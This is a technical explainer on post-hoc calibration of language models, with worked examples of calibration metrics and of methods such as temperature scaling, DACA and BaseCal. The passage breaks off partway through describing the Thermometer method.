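# Post-hoc calibration of language models from their last-layer representations: methods and limits

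## What calibration is and what the last layer of a language model holds

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence in its predictions matches how often those predictions are right. The idea comes largely from weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. The same standard applies to a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. The model should be correct on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

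Many models miss this standard, and greater accuracy does not bring them closer to it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an older 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer network. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that recent language models' confidence also exceeded their accuracy on average, with the most overconfidence on hard tasks and some underconfidence on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence as a number. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite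 reasonable accuracy.

Post-hoc calibration, or recalibration, tries to correct the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy after training. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits a small correction, called the calibrator, on questions whose right answers are known. The calibrator can be a single number or a small neural network. "Calibration" often refers to both the property and the procedure. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes the two, and distinguishes both from confidence estimation, the step that produces a score. That step matters more for language models than for image classifiers because there are several things a language model can be confident about.

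### What the confidence is about

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question with lettered options. The model's next token is the letter of its answer, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D serve as its confidence in each option. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated in this format. This result depended heavily on the format. Without letters, a model has to divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one option with "none of the above" also markedly reduced both accuracy and calibration.

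Option probabilities sum to one, so an option can receive 0.9 just because the others are worse. To measure confidence in a single answer, Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer from the model, put it into a new prompt with the question, and asked the model whether the proposed answer was true or false. They used the probability of the token "true", which they call P(True), as the confidence that the answer is correct. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and lay close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples helped mainly by improving calibration rather than by separating right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

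Confidence is harder to measure for a whole free-form answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token's probability gives the probability of the meaning they share. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. Unlike the product, the geometric mean doesn't penalize long answers for their length, but it is not the probability of any particular event, and a low value may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than fact. For paragraphs, *LITCAB* first splits the text into separate claims and computes a confidence for each, since one biography can contain both true and false statements.

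Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence by sampling instead. They draw many answers to the same question, have a second model reduce each to a short standard form, and count how often each form appears. If eight samples in ten amount to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.8. By this measure, base models, which have only been pretrained on text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-training with reinforcement learning made them miscalibrated.

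Calibration also requires choosing what counts as being right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the correctness of one response from the model's expected accuracy on the question. Because models usually sample their output at random, a model might solve a question in three attempts out of ten. Its confidence for that question should be 0.3, even though each response is either right or wrong. A calibrator fitted to one of these targets may not be calibrated for the other.

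### Four ways of scoring confidence

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes, within each bin, the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of them are right. The accuracies are 0.7 and 0.5, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

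If every answer instead gets a confidence of 0.62, the overall accuracy, all 100 answers fall into one bin. Confidence equals accuracy in that bin, so ECE is zero. But these confidences don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The loss lowers AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half (Gneiting and Walz, 2019, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*). The example has 62 right and 38 wrong answers, which makes 2,356 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 42 × 20 = 840 pairs, and 1,156 pairs are tied, so AUROC is (840 + 1,156/2) / 2,356, or about 0.60. When every answer has confidence 0.62, every pair is tied and AUROC falls to 0.5, the value for an uninformative score.

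The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) depend on both qualities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer at confidence 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81, and a right one gets 0.01. NLL is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to what happened, so the same two answers get penalties of 2.30 and 0.11. When a model chooses among several options or tokens, p is the probability it gave to the correct one. The NLL penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty, whereas the squared penalty cannot exceed 1. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

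The table adds one more case to the example, in which a calibrator changes 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.5.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.254 | 0.744 | 0.60 |
| Recalibrated: 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.60 |
| Constant: 0.62 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.664 | 0.50 |

ECE does not distinguish the recalibrated confidences from the constant. The Brier score and NLL do, and both are better for the recalibrated confidences. But both are also better for the constant than for the original confidences, whose overconfidence worsens the scores more than their modest ability to sort right answers from wrong ones improves them. Someone who chose between the original confidences and the constant by Brier score alone would pick the constant and lose the only information about which answers to trust.

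ECE's second weakness is that it depends on the choice of bins. The example doesn't show this because it has only two confidence values, whereas real scores are spread out. Wide bins can cancel errors. If 50 answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time and 50 answers at 0.6 are right 70% of the time, separate bins give an ECE of 0.1 and a single bin gives zero. Narrow bins can inflate ECE. With one answer per bin, even perfectly calibrated confidences near 0.5 produce gaps of about 0.5, because each answer is either right or wrong. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance.

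The choice of bins can change ECE enough to matter in practice. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed ECE with several binning schemes for the same set of GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidences on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With bins of equal width, ECE was 0.082 for 10 bins, 0.095 for 15 and 0.102 for 20. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it was 0.051. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers such as 90 and 95, so moving a bin's edge slightly can shift many answers into a different bin. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal counts and Liu and colleagues used ten of equal width, so their ECE figures are not directly comparable. A better estimator does not remove the difficulty entirely, because no method can consistently estimate the squared version of ECE from finite data without further assumptions, according to *A Ranking Approach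 for Measuring Calibration* (2026).

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score's sensitivity to two qualities has an exact form. Group the answers by confidence, and let q be the confidence in a group, a its accuracy and n its size. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the decomposition as

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(q − a)² + (1/N) Σ n·a(1 − a)

The first sum is the calibration error, in squared form. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.028. The second sum, the refinement error, is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.226. It is the loss that remains when every confidence equals the accuracy of its group, and it shrinks as the groups get closer to all right or all wrong.

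Refinement error mixes the difficulty of the questions with the quality of the score. Resin (2026) separates them in *Calibration in Context* by writing the score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall accuracy, here 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. Discrimination measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, and here it is 0.0096. The original score is therefore 0.028 − 0.0096 + 0.2356 = 0.254. The constant forecast has no miscalibration or discrimination, so its score equals the uncertainty.

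*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that refinement error is the lowest loss that post-hoc calibration can reach by applying any function to the model's predictions, and that calibration error is the part of the loss that such a function can remove. In the example, a calibrator that sees only the original confidence can therefore reduce the loss on these answers by at most 0.028.

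Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores cannot change AUROC, which, as Gneiting and Walz note, depends only on their order. Changing 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.5 makes the scores match the accuracy of the answers but leaves their ranking unchanged. To raise AUROC, a calibrator would need information that distinguishes answers with the same score, for instance the 42 right answers at 0.9 from the 18 wrong ones. Much of the disagreement over post-hoc calibration is about whether the model contains such information and whether a small correction can use it.

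A function that maps different scores to the same value can make predictions worse. Resin re-examined a method that recalibrates an image classifier one class at a time, replacing each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin. Averaged over seven models on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the method cut miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003 on Resin's scale, but it also reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score. An earlier comparison using only a calibration metric had rated this method best.

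### From hidden state to probability

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass a vector for each token position through a stack of layers. The final layer produces the last hidden state, h, a list of D numbers. The model then multiplies h by an output matrix W, which has one row of D numbers for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The product Wh contains V scores, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

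z = Wh,  p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

A toy model has two hidden dimensions and three tokens. Let h be (2, 1), and let the rows of W be (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Berlin". The logits are 3, 2 and 1, and the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so "Paris" remains the most probable token but with less confidence.

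In real models, the vocabulary is far larger than the hidden state. *CSV-Decode* (2025) puts typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and typical hidden dimensions at 4,096 to 8,192. GPT-3, with 50,257 tokens and 12,288 dimensions, needed more than 600 million parameters for this multiplication. All V logits are computed from only D numbers, so they cannot vary freely. A matrix of the logits for many different contexts has rank at most D (*Lost in Backpropagation*, 2026), so the output layer cannot represent every distribution over the vocabulary (*Copy-Paste Language Models*, 2026).

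The more important loss of information for calibration happens after the logits are computed. The softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, and taking the top probability as the confidence reduces thousands of numbers to one. Each stage is a function of the one before it, so the output can't contain any information about the answer that is missing from the last-layer representation h. How much more a calibrator can get from h in practice is disputed.

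A calibrator can attach at any of three points along this path. It can take the final probability and return another, such as changing 0.9 to 0.7. It can act one step earlier, on the logits, where the standard example is a single temperature for all questions. It can also read h itself. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) use a small network that takes last hidden states and predicts a temperature for a whole dataset. Liu and colleagues instead train one linear layer on h and add its output to the logits, so the correction can differ from token to token. A correctness probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether the answer is right, bypasses the softmax and produces its own confidence.

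What a calibrator can change depends on where it is attached. A strictly increasing function of the final probability leaves AUROC unchanged. A shared temperature has nearly the same effect, but it can reorder answers from different questions because the top probability after rescaling depends on all the logits. For example, if one question has option probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and another has 0.55 and 0.45, a temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.53, which reverses their order. The order of options within each question doesn't change, so the model's answers stay the same. A calibrator that takes h as input can change both the AUROC and the answers, but it has more parameters to fit and more ways to learn patterns peculiar to its training questions.

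That risk arises because calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. Guo and colleagues explicitly make the usual assumption that the data for fitting and testing the calibrator come from the same distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a calibrator was fitted on and the data it is applied to, whether in subject, difficulty or the form of the questions. Suppose the calibrator from the worked example, which lowers 0.9 to 0.7, is applied to a harder set where answers at 0.9 are right only half the time. The corrected confidence is still 0.2 too high. On an easier set where those answers are right 90% of the time, the original confidence was correct and the calibrator makes it 0.2 too low.

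A predictor may still discriminate well on a new type of question when it is no longer well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions alone to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, then tested its predictions on arithmetic. The AUROC was 0.93, but the Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC to 0.99 and lowered the Brier score to 0.042. The trivia-trained predictor already ranked the arithmetic questions well, and its main shortcoming was the scale of its probabilities.

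Researchers have drawn four conclusions about how to correct a model's confidence. One is that rescaling the output probabilities with a few parameters is enough, because the model's scores already rank its answers well and only the probabilities are off. Another is that the correction should use the last hidden state, because the calibrator can then treat two answers differently even if their probabilities are equal. A third is that the model's own weights have to change, because a small external correction cannot make up for what the model has not learned. The most cautious is that a correction made by any method holds only for the setting it was fitted to, so every new dataset, task or model needs its own labelled data.

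## The view that rescaling the output probabilities is enough

People who think rescaling is enough believe that post-training has mainly pushed the model's probabilities too close to 0 and 1. If they are right, rescaling with one or two parameters can correct most of the miscalibration, and a larger calibrator would add little. These parameters take little data to fit and add almost no computation when the model runs, and a temperature leaves the model's choice of answer unchanged.

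### Three simple calibrators

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, passes a score z through an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

q = σ(az + b),  σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

To recalibrate a confidence p, one can use its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), as the score. One then fits a and b by minimizing the NLL on labelled answers. In the earlier example, answers with confidence 0.9 were right 70% of the time, and answers with confidence 0.6 were right half the time. The fit gives a = 0.47 and b = −0.19, which turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.5. The slope a corrects confidences that are too extreme, and b shifts them all up or down.

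Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method, divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

q(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

If a question has four options with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at T = 1 are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the top option has a probability of 54.6/65.7, or 0.83. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls to 7.4/12.8, or 0.58. It approaches 0.25 as T grows and 1 as T shrinks towards zero.

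Minimizing the NLL on labelled questions gives the one value of T at which the average logit of the right answers equals the average logit that the rescaled probabilities predict. Suppose ten questions all have the logits above, and the right answer is the first option in six of them, the second in two, and the third and fourth in one each. The right answers have an average logit of 2.9. The original probabilities predict 3.59, and a temperature of 1.95 lowers the prediction to 2.9. The top probability becomes 0.59, close to the 60% of questions in which the first option is right.

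Temperature scaling has no equivalent of the intercept b in Platt scaling, so on a four-option question it cannot take the top probability below 0.25, even if the model does worse than chance. It also moves the top probability of every question in the same direction, so it cannot correct both errors in a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as Michael and colleagues found recent models to be.

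Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function f that minimizes Σ(f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The solution is a step function. Suppose five answers with confidences 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the second and third answers, so the fit averages those two and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can fit any distortion that preserves order, but here it treats a confidence of 0.5 as certainly wrong and 0.8 as certainly right on the basis of only five answers. It needs far more data than fitting a temperature does, and its flat steps create ties between answers that had different scores.

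Guo and colleagues compared such methods on 19 combinations of model and dataset. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, raised it to 0.255. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and the validation set had 5,000 images. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, but the learned multipliers were nearly all the same. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

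That conclusion only partly applies to language models. Matrix scaling failed because there were too many classes. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it came within about 0.002 of temperature scaling, and for a question with four lettered options it would have only 20 parameters. Temperature scaling was never clearly the best method on the four text datasets in the comparison, and isotonic regression did better on film reviews with five grades of sentiment (0.017 against 0.026).

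### Why the distortion might be uniform

Nakkiran and colleagues theorize that base models should be calibrated because pretraining minimizes the NLL of the training text. Suppose a model puts 0.7 on its leading answer across a group of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, this gives an average loss of 0.696, and lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. A miscalibrated model could therefore reduce its loss with a simple adjustment, which long training on this loss should find.

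Nakkiran and colleagues prove the first step of the argument. They consider all adjustments that raise or lower the weight of a model's leading answer according to its confidence in that answer, and show that the model is calibrated exactly when none of them would reduce its loss. The other steps are conjectures with partial support. One is that no adjustment a base model could easily learn would reduce its loss by much. Another is that an adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict, before writing a word, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct.

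This implies that even a base model may be miscalibrated when it reasons step by step before answering, because it cannot easily foresee its answer. A general belief that base models are well calibrated would not lead to this prediction. In tests on four datasets with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were indeed no longer reliably calibrated when they reasoned this way.

Reinforcement learning does not push a model toward calibrated probabilities the way minimizing the NLL does. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the better answer with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Minimizing the NLL would instead give p = 0.6. With this reward, the best p is 1 on every question where one answer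 is more likely to be right.

Kadavath and colleagues reported early evidence for this view in 2022. They plotted accuracy against predicted probability for a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to be helpful and harmless, and the curves lay far from the diagonal. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 brought the curves close to the diagonal on three different evaluations, with the same temperature used for all three. For logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the top probability from 0.83 to 0.51, so the overconfidence was large, but it was regular enough for one number to remove most of it. The experiment was brief, and they reported curves rather than calibration errors. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature could not repair.

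### The base model in place of labels

If post-training damages calibration, the base model can show what the confidence was like before. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, among other evidence, for such damage. Their method, DACA, fits a temperature to the post-trained model without labels, using the base model's probabilities as the target.

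The obvious way to do this is to run both models on unlabelled questions and choose the T that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

Σₖ p(k) · ln( p(k) / q(k) )

Here p is the base model's distribution over the options and q is the post-trained model's distribution at temperature T. The resulting model is underconfident because of the questions on which the two models choose different answers.

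Suppose the post-trained model has logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for options A to D, so it chooses A, while the base model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. No temperature can make B the post-trained model's most probable option. Rescaling can only bring its distribution closer to the base model's by flattening it, and here the divergence keeps falling as T goes to infinity. The base model's 0.1 is also a poor estimate of the probability that A is right. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate, so where the two models disagree, the post-trained model's answer tends to be right more often than the base model's probabilities imply.

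Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chosen option a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. The exact condition is slightly different. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *SupportCal* that a finite optimum exists only if the average logit, weighted by the base model's probabilities, exceeds the plain average. In the example, the weighted average is 1.5 and the plain average is 1.75, so no finite optimum exists. If the base probabilities were 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average would be 2.0 and the best temperature would be about 9. That is still far too high, since it lowers the confidence in A from 0.83 to 0.32.

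DACA drops every question on which the models' answers differ and fits T on the rest. For MMLU it fits a separate temperature to each of the 57 subjects. The table gives the average ECE across subjects for DACA and for a temperature fitted with labels.

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
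| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA matches the labelled fit partly because MMLU has few validation questions per subject, so the labelled fit had little data. The base model does not have to be the one the post-trained model was built from. With a small Gemma base model as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions.

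*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers by maximum likelihood, yields calibrated confidence, and that reinforcement learning and preference training cause overconfidence. However, Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.149 for a Llama-3.1-8B model on MedMCQA after supervised fine-tuning alone. The ECE rose to 0.251 after preference training and was 0.252 after reinforcement learning. Maximum likelihood favours calibration on the training text, which may not resemble medical exam questions. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE after the three stages to 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060, respectively.

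Dropping the disagreements discards many questions. In *SupportCal*'s tests, the median rate of disagreement between a post-trained model and its base was 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Adding some of these questions back to the fit improved calibration, with the best results at roughly half of them, but adding all of them made it worse again. *SupportCal* therefore keeps them all but gives each a weight, which is the product of two factors. The first is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer, divided by its probability for its own top answer. The second is the same ratio averaged over a few other pretrained models. If the base model gives the two answers 0.2 and 0.5, and the other models' ratios average 0.5, the question gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This weighting lowered the mean ECE from DACA's 0.067 to 0.051 across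 12 models on MedMCQA, and from 0.078 to 0.057 across seven on MathQA.

Weighting improves the choice of T but still applies one T to both kinds of question. *DiCal* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a second temperature for questions on which the two models disagree. To set the target confidence for these questions, it multiplies the probability that either model's answer is right by the probability that, if one is right, it is the post-trained model's. The first probability comes from the base model's output. To estimate the second, the method finds the layer after which the two models' predictions separate sharply and compares the support each answer receives from there on. If the base model gives the two answers a combined probability of 0.75, and the support from the later layers is two to one for the post-trained model's answer, the target confidence is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. On MMLU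 with Qwen3.5-9B, this method cut ECE from 0.138 to 0.007.

An earlier version of the method, Dual-Align, fitted a single temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, ECE was 0.108 before correction, 0.078 with DACA and 0.029 with Dual-Align, while a single temperature fitted with labels reached 0.015. Most of the error that DACA left came from choosing the wrong temperature, since a better single temperature could have removed it.

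### Recovering the base model's confidence directly

DACA works with a fixed list of options. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, extend the idea to free-form answers and drop the temperature altogether. Their first variant, ReEval, feeds the post-trained model's answer y₁ … yₙ to the base model and averages the probabilities it gives to the tokens:

c = (1/n) Σₜ P_base(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

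This requires running a second model in full for every answer. The other variant, Proj, avoids that by estimating the base model's last hidden state from the post-trained model's last hidden state, h. It learns a linear map, Ah + b, by minimizing the squared distance to the base model's actual hidden state on the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the estimate into token probabilities. Training requires questions but not their correct answers, and the post-trained model still writes its answers from its original hidden states.

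Proj is a borderline case of this view. It takes the hidden state as input, and with 4,096 dimensions its matrix A has almost 17 million entries, but it uses them only to reconstruct another model's output probabilities. If the two models have the same output matrix W, temperature scaling is a special case of Proj, because the logits are Wh and dividing h by T also divides them by T. Replacing the linear map with a three-layer network lowered the average ECE only from 0.138 to 0.123, and the network did worse on some combinations of model and dataset.

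The table gives the ECE for three instruction-tuned models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), on Natural Questions, another set of open questions, and on MMLU.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | ReEval | Proj | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
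| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.226 |
| Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Olmo2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.074 |
| Olmo2-7B, MMLU | 0.247 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.171 |

On TriviaQA, the base model works nearly as well as labels. On Natural Questions, it leaves an error of 0.23 or more, and a temperature fitted with labels does far better. The same is true on two other sets of open questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD. One likely reason is that the confidence measure averages token probabilities. If the first token of a name has a probability of 0.4 and the next two follow with a probability of 0.95 each, the average is 0.77, but the chance of producing the whole name is only 0.36. A base model with perfect token probabilities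 would therefore still look overconfident by this measure. Labels correct for this because they apply to the whole answer.

The labelled temperature's poor results on MMLU for Qwen and Olmo are probably weak evidence against temperature scaling, because DACA also fits only temperatures and reached 0.070 on Qwen and 0.056 on Olmo in the same comparison.

All these methods assume a well-calibrated base model, and that assumption is weakest for models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated in tests on mathematics and question answering. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives reason to expect this, since it does not predict calibration after step-by-step reasoning.

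### The ceiling of a single temperature

A single temperature gives the same confidence to two questions with the same logits. Suppose that after rescaling every answer has a confidence of 0.80. On the three quarters of questions where the base model agrees with the answer, 86% of the answers are right, and on the rest 62% are. Overall accuracy is 80%, so ECE is zero, yet the confidence is 0.06 too low for the first group and 0.18 too high for the second. *DiCal* introduces a version of ECE that accounts for agreement, to expose errors that cancel in this way.

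The experiments of Zollo and colleagues show the same limit in how well the scores rank answers. They sample two answers to each question, record whether the two match, and use these matches in place of labels to fit an isotonic regression on the first answer's average token probability. Over 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069 and the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.167, but AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647. Better ranking was possible on these questions, because the rate of agreement among 100 samples had an AUROC of 0.836. Isotonic regression also beat Platt scaling and temperature scaling at this task, so temperature scaling is not always the best choice even when the only goal is to correct the output.

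A defender of rescaling can accept all this and treat ranking as a separate job. Zollo and colleagues, for example, first obtain a score that sorts answers well and then fit a simple curve to put it on the right scale. The scale matters because someone who wants to act only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right needs a score of 0.9 to mean 90%. Rescaling helped with this in the experiments with DACA, where answers above a given confidence threshold were more accurate after rescaling than before. The gain comes mostly from accepting fewer answers, because a correction that preserves the order of the answers would select the same ones if the number accepted stayed the same.

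The other reply is to use more than one temperature. DACA fits one for each MMLU subject, and DiCal fits one for questions where the post-trained model agrees with the base model and another for questions where they disagree. Both keep the model's answers unchanged. Each group needs enough data for its own fit, and someone has to know which groups matter. DiCal also needs the base model's answer, which is not in the post-trained model's output, so two questions with identical logits can receive different confidences. This gives up part of the original claim that rescaling the output probabilities is enough, and dividing the questions more and more finely leads to a temperature that varies with the input.

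## The view that the correction should be read from the last hidden state

One way to vary the temperature with the input is to compute it from the last hidden state, h. The argument for this is that a model errs differently on different kinds of question, even at the same confidence, and that h contains enough information to identify the kind of question.

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions, each with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 85 of the history questions and 55 of the law questions right. Its underconfidence on history and overconfidence on law cancel, so ECE is zero, but a calibrator that could distinguish the two subjects would change the confidences to 0.85 and 0.55 and lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875.

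Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups without naming them in advance. They trained a network to place inputs with similar errors close together, then estimated the error at each input by averaging accuracy minus confidence over its neighbours. On synthetic data with three groups, where overconfidence in one cancelled underconfidence in another, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. Across four benchmarks and twelve language models, the error varied between inputs in many settings, though for some pairs of model and dataset it was much the same everywhere. This supports the first claim but not the second, because the network learns its own arrangement of the inputs.

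The right temperature also differs between domains. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and applied it to multiple-choice questions. For a post-trained Llama-3.1 model, ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251, whereas a temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions lowered it to 0.022. The Alpaca temperature also worsened calibration for Vicuna-7B, but improved it for OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

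The last hidden state is a natural place to look for the missing information because the confidence depends on so little of it. The relative probabilities of four lettered options depend only on three independent differences between their logits. If h has 4,096 dimensions, it can change in 4,093 independent directions without affecting those probabilities, so two questions can have identical option probabilities and very different hidden states.

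### KCal, a forerunner outside language

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022), in *Taking a Step Back with KCal*, had already calibrated ordinary classifiers from the layer before the output. Their method, KCal, discards the logits and compares a new case with stored cases whose classes are known. The probability of class k is the share of the total similarity that comes from stored cases of that class:

p(k) = Σ_{i in class k} φ(h, hᵢ) / Σᵢ φ(h, hᵢ)

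The function φ is large when two hidden vectors are close. If a patient's recording has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two stored recordings of seizures and 0.5 to one of another kind, KCal estimates the probability of a seizure as 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. Before comparing the vectors, KCal projects them to a lower dimension, 32 or fewer on most datasets. It learns the projection from the classifier's training data by minimizing the NLL, and uses separate calibration data to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance.

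Lin and colleagues wanted every class probability to be right, not only the top one, because a doctor has to weigh several possible diseases. They prove that as the calibration set grows, KCal's probabilities converge to the true class frequencies among cases with the same projected vector. But convergence is slow. With m stored cases of a class and d dimensions, the mean squared error of the underlying density estimate shrinks in proportion to m^(−4/(d+4)). At 32 dimensions the exponent is −1/9, so halving the error takes 512 times as many cases.

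Shen and colleagues calibrate only the top answer because a language model that predicts the next token has tens of thousands of classes, most of them rare. Their method and the other two below keep the logits and use h only to adjust them. All three methods date from 2023 and 2024, and their main results are for models of that time with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

### Thermometer: one temperature for each dataset

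A new task often has many questions but no labeled answers, so users cannot fit a temperature in the usual way. Thermometer, a method by Shen and colleagues, learns from other tasks with labeled answers to predict the temperature from the new task's questions.

A small network ψ turns the last hidden state at the end of each prompt into a positive number. The average of these numbers over the Nₖ prompts of task k is the task's temperature:

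τₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σₙ ψ(hₙ)

Training chooses the weights of ψ to maximize

Σₖ [ Σₙ ln p(yₙ | hₙ, τₖ) + λ ln g(τₖ) ]

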